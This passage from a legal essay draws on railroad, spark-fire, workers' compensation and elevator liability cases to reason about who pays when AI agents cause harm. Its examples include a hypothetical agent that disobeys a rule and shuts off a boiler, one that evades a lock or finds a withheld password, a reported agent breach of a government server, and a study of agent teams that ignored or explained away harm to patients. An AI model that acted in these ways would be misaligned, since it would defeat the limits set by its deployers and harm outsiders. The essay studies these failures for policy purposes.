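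A bridge farther up had burned and empty cars blocked one of the two tracks, so the company ordered its staff to keep the other clear for the Ariel. Jones, the conductor of the engine Lycoming, answered that he would go anyway and take the responsibility. On his way back, he met the Ariel on a curve. Derby jumped, fell and was badly hurt, and a jury awarded him $3,000.

The company argued that it had chosen Jones carefully and had forbidden the trip. Jones had a reputation for care and had never disobeyed an order before. The company also argued that Derby was a shareholder and a guest, and cited the rule that then stopped employees from suing their employer over one another's carelessness. Justice Robert Grier rejected these arguments. He wrote that an employer is liable for what an employee does in the course of the job, even if the employer had forbidden it, and that this liability does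 not depend on any contract with the victim.

Grier relied on an English case about a coachman. The coachman's employer had told him where to take the carriage, but he went off to deliver a parcel of his own and hit an old woman on the way back. The employer was liable because he had entrusted the coachman with the carriage and so given him the power to misuse it. He would not have been liable if a servant had taken the carriage out of the coach-house without his knowledge.

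Grier also gave practical reasons. Employees' carelessness caused a large proportion of railroad accidents, and he thought only strict obedience could prevent them. If disobedience were a defense, he reasoned, most victims would recover nothing and companies would let discipline slip. Carriers that used "the powerful but dangerous agency of steam" had to take the greatest possible care of their passengers, even those who rode for free. Florida's courts later used the case to support their own rule about cars.

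Grier went further and wrote that entrusting a locomotive to someone who will not obey orders is itself negligent. This is hard to reconcile with the facts, because nothing in Jones's record could have warned the company. In effect, the U.S. Supreme Court imposed liability without fault on the railroad but called it negligence.

That description could still help the clinic. Negligent entrustment is the firm's own wrong, so it does not matter that software cannot commit a wrong. A court could hold that the firm had a duty to give control of boilers only to an agent that follows orders, and treat the agent's disobedience as proof that the firm broke that duty. The trial judge in Derby's case similarly told the jury that an employer has a duty "to select servants who will obey". The firm could not then escape liability by pointing to its instruction about the boilers. Because it would have to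 pay for the flood, it would have good reason to pay for an agent that obeys prohibitions and to test that obedience before winter.

A modern court might not go that far. An agent with a clean record would be in Jones's position, and a court that required some warning sign, as negligent entrustment law normally does, would not hold the firm liable. Discipline also works differently. The railroad fired Jones, which must have influenced its other conductors. The building firm can stop using its agent, but the developer's other customers may still be using the same model, and only the developer can retrain it.

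The firm gave its agent access to the boilers, so it resembles the employer in the coach-house example who entrusted the carriage to his servant. If the firm had instead withheld the boiler password and the agent had found it in an old maintenance file, the firm could compare itself to the employer whose servant took the carriage without permission. The clinic would answer that the agent was still trying to cut the firm's energy bill, whereas the servant might have taken the carriage for his own purposes. If courts accepted the firm's comparison, deployers would have a strong reason to restrict access, but less reason to care what an agent does when it gets around the restriction.

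Grier's demand for the greatest possible care probably would not cover the clinic, because it concerned people the company was carrying. The firm's own tenants are a closer match. They depend on the firm for heat much as a passenger depends on the railroad, and they cannot inspect the agent. An agent that controls boilers in January can kill people, while one that schedules window cleaning usually can't, so it would make little sense to hold both to the standard Grier set for steam power.

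### Fires from sparks

Sparks from steam engines sometimes set fire to buildings and crops beside the line, and even a careful company could not stop every spark. In *St. Louis and San Francisco Railway Company v. Mathews* (1897), the U.S. Supreme Court traced how English and American law dealt with the damage.

In medieval England, a person whose fire spread to a neighbor's property generally had to pay for the damage, unless a storm or other unforeseeable accident had spread it. Parliament relaxed this rule for accidental house fires in 1707. In *Vaughan v. Taff Vale Railway* (1860), an English appeal court held that a railway that had taken every precaution was not liable for spark fires if Parliament had authorized it to use locomotives. A railway without that express authority still had to pay, even if it had been careful.

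Lord Justice Bramwell objected to this result in an 1880 case about a steam engine on a public road. He wrote that the user of a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and that if the machine earned too little to cover that damage, the public would be better off without it. This is the argument about activity from the driving example.

American courts also generally required proof of negligence. Gifford attributes the rise of the negligence rule in the nineteenth century mainly to machines such as locomotives, which caused injuries severe enough to threaten useful industries with very large bills. Several legislatures, however, made railroads liable for spark fires without that proof. An 1837 Massachusetts law made railroads pay for these fires unless they could show they had used all due caution. In 1840 the state removed that defense, so a railroad had to pay however careful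 it had been. Maine and New Hampshire passed similar laws in 1842.

The Massachusetts law also gave railroads an insurable interest in property along their routes. People normally cannot insure a stranger's barn, because they lose nothing if it burns. A railroad now would lose money if the barn burned, so the law let it insure the barn and replace unpredictable bills with a regular premium.

Connecticut reached the same rule more slowly, and its reasons are the most relevant to AI. Victims there found it extremely hard to prove that a railroad had been negligent, even when it had. In 1840 the state made the fire itself evidence of negligence, which the railroad could rebut. This did not help enough, because a company could easily produce evidence of its own care and a farmer could seldom answer it. So in 1881 the state made railroads liable whether or not they had been negligent. A developer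 defending its training methods against the clinic would have the same advantage as the railroads, and it would be greater because few outsiders could follow the evidence.

Missouri adopted strict liability on March 31, 1887. That August, a spark from a St. Louis and San Francisco engine burned down a house, a barn and outbuildings beside the line in St. Louis County. The railroad argued that the new law took its property without due process, treated it unequally and broke the contract the state had made with it by authorizing it to use steam. It also argued that a company doing lawful business carefully should not have to pay for such damage.

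The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in an opinion by Justice Horace Gray that draws heavily on state decisions. Missouri's own court had pointed out that the landowner, like the railroad, was acting lawfully, but had not started a dangerous machine. An Iowa court had described spark fires as a loss that must fall on one of two innocent parties, and left the choice to the legislature. The Iowa court added that strict liability might hold back progress or might encourage railroads to invent better equipment, and that only experience could show which.

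### Whether landowners would take less care

If the railroad pays for every fire, a farmer has less reason to keep hay away from the track. The economist Ronald Coase used spark fires to make this point in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that both sides contribute to the loss, since the fire requires both the train and the crop. A much earlier federal opinion, *Zopfi v. Postal Telegraph Cable Co.*, makes a similar observation about a hypothetical haystack set on fire by a locomotive's spark.

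Suppose a farmer can prevent $50 of expected fire damage a year by leaving a strip of land bare, at a cost of $20, and the railroad can prevent the same damage with a spark-catching device that costs $40. Leaving the strip bare is cheaper, but under a spark statute the farmer plants it anyway, because the railroad will pay for any fire. Coase answered that if bargaining costs little, the railroad can offer the farmer $30 to leave the land bare, and both gain. With hundreds of farms along a line, the bargaining may cost more than it saves.

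Judges have disagreed about how much care to expect of the landowner. In *LeRoy Fibre Co. v. Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway* (1914), sparks set fire to flax straw that a company had stacked on its own land near the track, and the company claimed that the railroad had been negligent. The majority held that owners using their land lawfully don't have to guard against a railroad's negligence. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that an owner should not be able to make the railroad pay if the owner had put the straw so close to the track that even a well-run train would probably burn it.

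Legislatures can deal with part of the problem by writing exceptions. Connecticut's 1881 law did not cover owners whose negligence had contributed to the fire. The South Carolina statute quoted in *Dean v. Charleston and Western Car. R. R.* excluded property placed on the railroad's land unlawfully or without the railroad's consent. A law on AI agents could similarly exclude people who had tampered with the agent that harmed them.

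Coase's concern is weak in the clinic's case. The clinic did not know that an agent ran the boilers next door, so it could not prepare for the agent's mistakes or bargain with the firm about them. It could keep equipment off the floor or install a water alarm, but it has reason to do those things anyway, because pipes also burst for other reasons. The concern is stronger for computer systems. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI's agent used a flaw in a government server. If deployers paid for every break-in, some server owners might put less effort into finding such flaws. An exception for seriously careless victims would address this, but it would also let deployers argue about the victim's conduct in every case.

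### What would play the part of the spark

Under a spark statute, a railroad was liable even if nobody had done wrong. The landowner had to show only that a fire from the railroad's engine had burned the landowner's property. A similar statute for AI agents would therefore avoid the problem that software cannot commit a tort. The clinic would not have to find a careless employee, compare the agent to a caretaker or ask a judge to evaluate the agent's training.

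The firm would have a strong incentive to reduce the risk because it would face the full expected loss of $200 a winter. An agent with half the risk would save it $100. The firm could choose the cheapest way to reduce the risk, whether a better model, a frost alarm or a person who approves every shutdown. It would need enough money or insurance to pay, so the old provision on insurance is worth copying in some form.

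It is harder to decide what event should trigger liability. Nobody wants an engine to set barns on fire, so every such fire is a failure. But an agent's actions are mostly what its deployer wants, and the same action can be right or wrong depending on the circumstances. Shutting off a boiler, for example, is sensible when it is leaking gas. Deployers also can't be liable for every loss their agents cause. If they were, a shop would owe money to a competitor whose customers its agent had attracted with lower prices.

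Liability would be better triggered by listed kinds of harm to outsiders than by disobedience. The building firm's agent did break an explicit rule, but if liability depended on that, a deployer could reduce its liability by giving fewer rules. One listed harm could be physical damage that results from a command an agent sends to a machine. The clinic would have to prove that the agent shut off the boiler, that the pipes froze as a result and what the damage cost. Another could be entry into a computer without the owner's permission, with staff time included in the loss. This would cover the work that the Medicare breach created for Services Australia. The false report to the clinic's bank would need a separate category, because it involves neither property damage nor unauthorized access to a computer.

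Any such list would leave gaps, as the spark statutes did by covering only fire. A legislature can still begin, as those statutes did, with one well-understood harm and leave the rest to ordinary negligence law. A narrow rule may also be easier to pass than the general liability bills that have failed so far.

Proving where the harm started could be difficult. In 1847 a Massachusetts court applied the spark statute to a building across the street from one that an engine had set on fire, because the first fire had caused the second. Agents can pass on mistakes in a similar way. The building firm's agent might have shut off the boiler because a weather company's agent sent it a false forecast, which came from a third agent that no longer exists. A barn fire beside a railroad usually had only one likely source, but the clinic would need the agents' logs to find the source of its flood. The certificates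 that Arbel and colleagues propose would make those logs much easier to follow, and a legislature could require them without giving the owners limited liability.

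## Railroads and their workers: the fellow-servant rule and its replacements

Under the fellow-servant rule, an employer was not liable when one employee's carelessness injured another. Railroad workers therefore usually could not make the railroad pay for harm caused by careless coworkers, although passengers and neighbors often could. The leading American case on the rule arose from a derailment near Boston.

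### The engineer and the switchman

Nicholas Farwell drove passenger trains for the Boston and Worcester Railroad at two dollars a day. On October 30, 1837, his train derailed at a switch that another employee, Whitcomb, had allegedly left in the wrong position, and a wheel crushed Farwell's right hand. Whitcomb had a good record, and Farwell knew him. The railroad denied that Whitcomb had been careless but accepted the claim for the sake of argument, so that the highest court in Massachusetts could rule on liability. In *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842), Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw ruled that the railroad would owe Farwell nothing even if Whitcomb had been careless.

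Shaw accepted that an employer is liable to strangers for its employees' carelessness. But a worker has a contract with the employer, and the two can agree on who bears which risks. Farwell's contract did not cover these risks, so Shaw had to infer who bore them. He reasoned that people who take a dangerous job accept its ordinary risks, including careless coworkers, and are paid for doing so. Farwell was earning more than he had in his earlier job as a machinist. Shaw also thought workers were well placed to protect themselves, since each could watch the others, report misconduct, and leave if the employer did nothing. He expected this to keep them safer than a right to sue would.

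Farwell's lawyer objected that an engineer cannot watch a switchman who works far down the track. Shaw replied that courts could never draw a workable line between departments. Men making the same rope might stand hundreds of feet apart, out of sight of one another, while blacksmiths a few feet apart worked independently. Shaw had a fair point about drawing lines, but he did not show how Farwell could have protected himself. He seems to have noticed this weakness, because he added that the railroad's immunity rested on the contract and not on the workers' ability to watch each other. He even suggested that Farwell might have had a claim if one company had owned the track and another the trains, since Farwell would then have been a stranger to Whitcomb's employer, though no better able to see the switch.

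Shaw justified carriers' strict duties toward passengers on a different ground, that the law puts a risk on whoever can best guard against it. By that test, the railroad should probably have paid Farwell too, since it hired the switchmen and could supervise them.

Shaw's view of wages has more support. *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (Moore and Viscusi, 1989) found that employers pay lower wages where injured workers receive higher benefits, which suggests that wages include something for risk. The argument hardly applies to software, because an AI agent earns no wages and cannot be injured. It fits the contract between a developer and a deployer better. A building firm that buys a cheap agent with few guarantees has arguably accepted some risk in return for the price. But the flooded clinic received no discount, and it is a stranger under Shaw's own reasoning.

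### How three defenses worked together

Employers had two other defenses. Contributory negligence defeated a claim if the worker's own carelessness had helped cause the accident. Assumption of risk defeated it if the danger was an ordinary part of the job, or one the worker had known about and accepted. Any of the three defenses could defeat the claim of a brakeman who lost a hand while coupling two cars. If he knew the coupling was defective, he had assumed the risk. If the engineer had backed up too fast, the fellow-servant rule barred the claim. If the brakeman had reached in at the wrong moment, he was contributorily negligent.

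A worker who avoided all three defenses still had to prove the employer had been careless. Witnesses often worked for the same employer and feared losing their jobs, and a final decision could take four years. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, collected surveys of what victims received, most of them from the years just before the law changed. About 43% of the families of workers killed outside the railroads received nothing from the employer. Counting those families, the average payment was 56% of one year's earnings, while the lost wages were worth ten to twenty years' earnings. At least 40% of workers with nonfatal injuries received nothing, and that figure is probably too low because employers underreported accidents.

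Investigators blamed employers for at most 48% of accidents, so even a perfectly run negligence system would have left many victims without compensation. These numbers therefore don't prove that courts were ignoring their own rules. But the low payments meant that employers bore only a small part of the cost of an accident. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, argues that American industry developed with little attention to safety because accidents cost employers so little. In 1889, 8.5 of every 1,000 American trainmen died at work, twice the British rate. Long distances, heavy freight traffic and sparse signaling also contributed to the difference.

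### Couplers and brakes

Coupling cars was among the most dangerous jobs on a railroad. With the old link-and-pin coupler, a brakeman stood between two cars and guided a metal link into a socket as the cars came together. Employers often judged a brakeman's experience by how many fingers he had lost, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993).

The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. Trains also needed enough power brakes for the engineer to control their speed without brakemen having to turn hand brakes on top of moving cars. A railroad that broke the law faced a fine of $100 for each violation and could not argue that an injured worker had assumed the risk of the illegal equipment, even if the worker had known about it. Regulators extended the deadline for couplers and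 brakes from January 1898 to August 1900.

McDonald gives the number of trainmen killed and injured each year in coupling accidents:

| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.7 | 49 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.0 | 28 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.7 | 11 |

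The law brought about only part of the improvement. Aldrich notes that railroads had begun to fit the new equipment after 1888 because it also made them more productive. But injuries fell by more than half between 1899 and 1901, just as the extended deadline passed, which suggests that the law sped up the change. As a rough comparison, the death rate from coupling fell by about a fifth in Britain between 1889 and 1901, and by more than half in the United States.

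In 1908 the U.S. Supreme Court held that railroads had an absolute duty to meet the standard for the height of drawbars, the bars that carry the couplers, and that reasonable care was no defense. George Taylor, a brakeman, had died between two cars whose drawbars were at different heights. The standard required drawbars to be 34.5 inches above the rails on an empty car and allowed them to sink by up to three inches under a load.

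The court also found that the trial judge had misled the jury by saying that a fully loaded car had to measure exactly 31.5 inches. The railroad's witnesses had measured the loaded car at 32.5 inches, which was legal. A jury could settle such a dispute from measurements, without judging how well the railroad ran its repair shops.

The duty had limits. The judge at Taylor's trial told the jury that Taylor's own carelessness would still defeat the claim. The U.S. Supreme Court later held in *St. Louis & San Francisco Railroad Company v. Conarty* (1915) that the coupler rule covered only injuries from the danger it was meant to prevent, that of workers having to go between cars to couple and uncouple them.

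### From fault to fixed payments

The Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908 covered workers on interstate railroads. They still had to prove negligence, but a coworker's negligence now counted as the railroad's. A worker's own carelessness reduced the damages instead of ending the claim, and did not count if the railroad's violation of a safety law contributed to the injury. Except in cases involving such a violation, the railroad could still argue that the worker had assumed the risk, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Southern Railway Co. v. Crockett* (1914). Aldrich estimates that the cost to a railroad of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000.

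Between 1911 and 1921, forty-three states adopted workers' compensation for most other workers. Employers paid for injuries arising from the job whether or not anyone had been careless. New Jersey's 1911 law gave the family of a worker who died 45% of his wage for up to 300 weeks, within fixed limits, and $100 for the funeral. For a worker earning the average wage, this was worth about two and a half years' earnings. Payments were more certain, but injured workers received at most two-thirds of their lost income.

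These laws would differ in how they treat injuries caused by agents. Suppose the building firm's agent restarts a boiler while a human caretaker is repairing it, and scalds him. Under a law like that of 1908, he would have to show that a person was negligent, and software is not a person. Workers' compensation avoids this problem because he would have to show only that he was hurt on the job, but the clinic has no such scheme to claim under.

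Gifford predicted a similar scheme for self-driving cars, which would extend that advantage to outsiders. The firm's incentive to reduce risk would then depend heavily on the size of the payments. If the scheme paid two-thirds of the clinic's loss, the firm's expected cost would be about $133 a winter instead of $200. An agent with half the risk would prevent $100 of expected harm each winter but save the firm only about $67.

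### Whether work became safer

Workers' compensation gave employers more reason to prevent accidents, but it also reduced a worker's financial loss from an injury. Economists call the resulting drop in workers' caution moral hazard. The effect on accidents therefore depended on whether employers or workers changed their behavior more. Fishback and Kantor's *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (2000) reviews studies that reached opposite results.

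James Chelius used death certificates from 26 states for 1900 to 1940 to study deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles, 87% of which happened in workplaces. After controlling for differences in safety regulation, he found that deaths fell both where states had weakened employers' defenses and where they had adopted workers' compensation. David Buffum later reanalyzed the data with more controls. In some of his results, the effect of workers' compensation was smaller and could have been due to chance. Buffum also found that the federal liability law had reduced railroad accidents.

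In coal mining, the change seems to have increased deaths. Price Fishback compared death rates in the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, adjusting for safety regulation, coal prices, cutting machines, strikes and days the mines were open. The death rate was 20% higher under laws that weakened employers' defenses and 28% higher under workers' compensation. A 20% increase meant one more death a year for every 965 men working full time. Better reporting could explain part of the increase, but deaths are hard to hide, and Buffum found similar increases in a separate sample.

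Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to what employers had to spend to prevent accidents. A factory owner could put a guard over a blade, and one foreman could watch a whole floor. Miners worked in scattered rooms underground and were paid by the ton, so a miner who stopped to prop up the roof earned less. Once compensation was certain, some took more chances. Employers would have needed many more supervisors to stop them, and paying the claims was cheaper. Fishback and Kantor conclude that miners were not worse off, because they were trading safety for higher earnings. That assumes miners judged the danger accurately, which is doubtful because roof falls are hard to predict.

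Modern studies disagree too, partly because some measure deaths and others measure injuries. Moore and Viscusi used 1982 data on workers and federal records of deaths on the job to estimate that deaths would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. Chelius's *The Control of Industrial Accidents* covers 2,627 firms in 13 states in 1967 and finds that higher benefits went with higher rates of injury. Good benefits may lead workers to take more risk of minor injuries, such as sprains, or to exaggerate them, but few people take more risk of dying because their family would be paid. Employers also save more by preventing a death than by preventing a sprain.

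Small companies paid nearly the same insurance premium whatever their accident record, and Aldrich finds that the new laws had little effect on these companies. A firm that deploys AI agents would likewise have little reason to buy safer ones if its insurer charged every customer the same premium.

The prospect of compensation does not make an agent hurry, so the miner's moral hazard has no exact counterpart in software. The closest match is the developer, which can correct some failures far more cheaply than the deployer can but has less reason to do so if the law makes only the deployer pay. A deployer can demand a guarantee or a lower price in response, but a small building firm may have little bargaining power.

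Mine owners chose to pay claims instead of hiring supervisors, and firms that use AI agents will probably make similar choices. Suppose the building firm can halve its $200 expected loss either by paying someone $500 a winter to read the agent's logs or by spending $20 on a setting that blocks boiler shutdowns. Even under strict liability, it will buy the setting but not hire the log reader, because halving the loss saves only $100.

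### Agents that watch one another

Firms increasingly run several agents at once. The building firm might use one to set temperatures, another to order repairs and a third to pay the bills. If the clinic sues, the firm could argue, much as Shaw did, that agents working side by side catch one another's mistakes, so using several was reasonable care.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested something close to this. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how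 much safety to give up.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and five or less for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A deployer therefore can't tell how a team of copies of a model will behave on a task from how a single copy behaves, or from how the team behaves on a different task.

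The transcripts of the sepsis task suggest why. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and so less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. The average gap shrank by 84% after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. An AI model labeled the transcripts and had to support each label with a quotation, but it was shown each result beforehand, which could have influenced its labels. The same behavior explained the gap less well in the news task.

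Shaw's remedy did not work reliably. The researchers had the programmers review one another's work, and in another version told reviewers to look for safety problems. They also told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw. None of these changes closed the gap in the sepsis task. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models, so distance, which Farwell's lawyer had raised as a difficulty, may have been part of the problem.

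Putting one agent in charge of safety worked better. The manager named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and wrote a document setting out what safety required. With both changes, the teams' results returned to the range of single agents on the sepsis task and came close to it on the news task for all but one model.

Farwell could lose a hand through a coworker's carelessness, and he could quit. AI agents don't fear injury and can't quit, so there is little reason to expect Shaw's reasoning to hold for them. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that people often want an agent to stay within its assigned task. The repair agent that sees a frost warning but does nothing because it has no repair order may be following its instructions perfectly.

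The result is most useful for showing what a careful deployer could do. All the models came from one company, and the tasks forced a choice between two goals, so a court should not use the numbers to predict what would happen with boilers. But the clinic could establish from the agents' instructions whether a firm put anyone in charge of the whole system, without examining how the developer trained the model. That choice is also the firm's own. If courts treated the lack of a safety lead as evidence of carelessness, deployers would have good reason to appoint one, and a firm could not defend itself merely by pointing to the number of agents that reviewed the work.

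### A coupler for agents

A legislature could instead require a particular safeguard and make deployers liable whenever it was missing or failed, as the Safety Appliance Act did for couplers. The best candidate is probably a lock that only a person can release on listed actions, such as shutting off heat in an occupied building. This would be a stricter form of the approval step that Yao proposed. Other candidates are a spending limit, Yao's tamper-proof log and a switch that stops the agent immediately. An inspector could test each safeguard by telling the agent to attempt a forbidden action and checking whether the safeguard worked.

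Under the reasoning in Taylor's case, the building firm would be liable if the lock failed, however carefully the firm had maintained it. That would give the firm a strong reason to buy a good lock and test it often. Under *Conarty*, if the lock was meant to prevent physical damage, its failure would not help the clinic recover for a false report to its bank.

Couplers were easier to specify than a lock that keeps an AI agent from shutting off a boiler until a person releases it. Every freight car needed the same part to do the same thing, and the part was safe if nobody had to stand between the cars. Shutting off a boiler may be harmless in July and disastrous in January. An agent could also get around the lock by setting the temperature to just above zero, which freezes the pipes without technically shutting anything off. The automatic coupler removed the worker from danger, while a lock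 still relies on the person who releases it. There is also no measurement comparable to the 34.5-inch drawbar height for whether a model respects a prohibition.

The process that set the railroads' standard is easier to copy. Congress let the industry's association choose the height of the drawbars by a deadline, and directed a federal commission to choose it if the association failed to. Agent developers could draw up the list of locked actions on the same terms. They would need oversight, because industries tend to shape such rules in their own favor. Fishback found that large coal companies pressed for safety rules that officials would enforce more against miners than against managers. Developers might similarly prefer a rule requiring users to read warnings.

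A mandate also needs to address a large enough risk. Coupling accounted for 44% of casualties when the 1893 Act passed. The railroad rules that followed dealt with smaller risks and, by Aldrich's account, achieved little. Chelius found that by 1967 state safety standards were generally not reducing injuries, except perhaps in the largest workplaces. Nobody yet has figures showing which action by AI agents causes the most harm, so a legislature would do better to start with logs and incident reports. The federal government likewise published its first statistics on railroad accidents a few years before it required couplers.

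## Elevators: carriers without an operator

Like a train, an elevator carries strangers, but its owner is usually a landlord, hotel or shop that charges no fare. Courts had to decide whether such an owner was a common carrier, meaning a business that transports the public and owes passengers more than ordinary care. They later had to decide who was liable when elevators ran without a human operator, which is closer to the problem AI agents raise.

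### The utmost care

In 1878, a customer named Treadwell was riding a hydraulic elevator down from the third floor of a San Francisco store, at the owners' request, when it fell to the basement and broke his leg. In *Treadwell v. Whittier* (1889), California's highest court held that the owners owed him the "utmost care and diligence of very cautious persons", the same standard that applied to stagecoaches and railroads. Justice Thornton, writing for the court, quoted the passage on steam power from Derby's case. He reasoned that passengers can't help themselves when the machinery breaks, that old and infirm people use elevators daily, and that owners profit from them.

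The owners had to use the kind of equipment that experience had shown to be safest, though they did not have to try every new invention. They also had to check for hidden flaws with the best tests reasonably practicable. Thornton cited a New York case about a railroad axle with a flaw inside the iron. Nobody could see the flaw in the finished car, but the manufacturer could have found it by bending the axle before attaching the wheels. The railroad was liable even though it had bought the car from a reputable maker.

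Thornton applied the same rule to elevators. As he saw the law, a passenger had no claim against the manufacturer because they had no contract, but the owner could choose the manufacturer and demand guarantees. Victims can now sue manufacturers directly, but the owner still chooses the manufacturer. If the building firm owed the utmost care, it would be liable for its developer's careless training of the model even if the firm could not have detected the problem. It would then have good reason to ask how a developer tests its models before buying one.

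Minnesota's highest court took the same view of hotels that year. The cable of a hotel elevator had broken after three or four years of use, apparently without an earlier accident. The owner wanted the judge to tell the jury it could presume a machine safe if it had always proved safe and was not obviously dangerous. In *Goodsell v. Taylor* (1889), Chief Justice Gilfillan rejected this because cables wear out, and only an examination can show whether one has become unsafe. Software does not wear out, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, so three winters without a flood would not show that a new model installed in December was safe.

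Marker, a visitor to a Cincinnati office building, was stepping into an elevator when, by his account, the operator started it too soon. He lost his balance, and the rising car caught him against the floor above. The building's owner argued that the strict standard covered only the machinery, not the operator's conduct. The trial judge, William Howard Taft, rejected that argument in *Marker v. Mitchell* (1893) and required a careful and skilled operator, because passengers entrust their bodies entirely to the owner's control. On appeal, in *Mitchell v. Marker* (1894), Judge Lurton saw no difference in principle between carrying people horizontally and carrying them vertically. The ruling that the standard covers the operator's conduct matters for AI agents because an agent can make a disastrous decision while its software is running normally.

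### Reasonable care

On December 6, 1898, Walter Griffen took an elevator from the eighth floor of a New York office building to the basement. The car descended unusually fast, passed the basement, hit the bumpers at the bottom of the shaft and bounced. Iron counterweights of forty to sixty pounds each then fell through its roof, and one killed him. The trial judge told the jury that the building's owner owed the utmost care, and the jury found the owner liable.

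In *Griffen v. Manice* (1901), New York's highest court ordered a new trial. Judge Cullen agreed that vertical and horizontal travel were alike, but noted that the building's owner was not in the business of carrying people and charged no fare. The owner had only invited in people who had business there, and so owed them reasonable care. The law had never required more than that for boilers and electric wiring, which could also kill people. Cullen expected inventors to bring many more dangerous appliances into buildings and thought a separate standard for each would cause great confusion.

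Reasonable care still increases with the danger. Cullen wrote that a sensible man leaves his furniture unguarded but locks up his jewelry. A duty of utmost care would require the latest elevator and the most skilled operators, even in a small building where a servant ran the elevator between other jobs. Anyone who wanted more protection could take the stairs, though that argument is weak for an office on the eighth floor. Judge Bartlett, dissenting, noted that owners of tall buildings could not rent them without elevators, and that elevators carried millions of passengers a year.

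Rhode Island followed New York in *Edwards v. Manufacturers Building Co.* (1905), where Chief Justice Douglas explained that a carrier's special duty comes from its relation to the public, not from the danger of the trip. A man who drives a friend in his automobile owes only ordinary care, though the ride may be as dangerous as one in a public coach. In Massachusetts, Chief Justice Holmes observed in *Seaver v. Bradley* (1901) that the owner of an office elevator could refuse to carry a visitor, which a common carrier may not do. But Holmes was only interpreting a statute and did not decide how much care the owner owed. California has kept its stricter rule, but *Elevators and escalators* (Bove, 2017) counts it among only a few states that treat elevator owners as common carriers.

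As in the railroad cases, the flooded clinic is not a passenger. Thornton's argument about helplessness fits it well, but he was explaining what a carrier owes its passengers, and a court would have to extend his reasoning to cover a neighbor. Cullen's approach would cover the clinic more naturally. His list of dangerous appliances included a boiler, and a firm that lets software control one may need to take more precautions to meet the same standard of reasonable care.

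The higher standard could also cause waste. In the earlier example, paying someone $500 a winter to read the agent's logs would prevent only $100 of expected harm. Reasonable care would not require that expense, but the utmost care might if other firms had found that reading logs worked. Some firms would then pay for it, and others would stop using agents that were worth having.

### Inferring carelessness from an accident

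Griffen's family could not show what had gone wrong in the elevator. Cullen allowed the jury to infer carelessness anyway, under a rule called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The rule applies if the accident is a kind that does not ordinarily happen when people take proper care, and the defendant controlled what caused it. The defendant can rebut the inference with its own evidence, and is usually the only party able to find out the cause.

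Cullen used "accident" to mean the circumstances as well as the injury. A train passenger hitting the seat in front does not by itself suggest carelessness by the railroad, but it does if it happens because the train has derailed.

The owner argued that the rule protected only certain people, such as a carrier's passengers and travelers on a public road. Cullen answered that the rule depended on how the accident happened, not on the relationship between the parties. In one earlier case, a building had collapsed into a street and injured a traveler. The court allowed the jury to infer carelessness, because buildings do not ordinarily fall without it unless there is a storm or some other outside force. In another, a flywheel had burst and a piece of it had killed a man in a saloon across the street. The court refused the inference, because flywheels often burst for reasons that science could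 not discover. The clinic can therefore use the rule without being a passenger, if it can show that a flood like its own does not ordinarily happen without carelessness.

The agent's disobedience helps the clinic, because it sounds like something that proper training and restricted permissions would prevent. But it is hard to know how often such failures happen to firms that take proper care. Suppose ten thousand firms use heating agents and, at the rate assumed earlier, about ten flood a neighbor each winter. A jury can fairly infer carelessness from a flood if careless firms cause eight of the ten, but the inference will usually be wrong if careful firms cause eight because even well-trained agents occasionally misjudge frost. Floods are equally rare either way, so a court cannot use their rarity to decide whether the inference is sound.

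Courts had seen many buildings stand and many elevators run safely before they inferred carelessness from an accident. A new agent has no comparable record, and after an update, the previous version's record may be a poor guide. A concurring opinion in *Treadwell v. Whittier* questioned whether even a coach's sudden, unexplained overturn on a good road would be enough to prove carelessness.

*Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) is more optimistic and argues that detailed data logs let courts infer fault without finding a faulty line of code. Its main example is a crash in San Francisco in December 2017. A self-driving car owned by Cruise, a General Motors company, began to change lanes at twelve miles an hour, then moved back and hit a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson. The police blamed Nilsson, who sued, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. Logs would help a court in such a case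 because people already know how a careful driver changes lanes. The building firm's logs could show that the agent read a temperature of ten degrees and then shut off the boiler, but not how often careful firms' agents do the same.

An expert could give the model the January readings a thousand times in a simulator, which would provide evidence that a fallen elevator does not. If the model shut off the boiler in four hundred runs, ordinary testing would almost certainly have revealed the problem, but if it did so only once, careful testing might have missed it. A court could order this test only if the developer had kept the version that failed, so a legislature that wanted to use this evidence would have to require developers to keep old models for some years.

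### Elevators without operators

Push-button elevators removed the danger and expense of an operator, and several hundred were in use in the United States by 1904. An operator ran one in a Kansas City apartment house until shortly after a new owner bought the building, and then the tenants ran it themselves. On May 13, 1904, five-year-old Dorothy Fisher got in and pushed the button for the second floor, although her parents had forbidden her to use the elevator. The car had no door of its own, and as it rose, it crushed her leg against the floor above. A jury awarded her $4,500.

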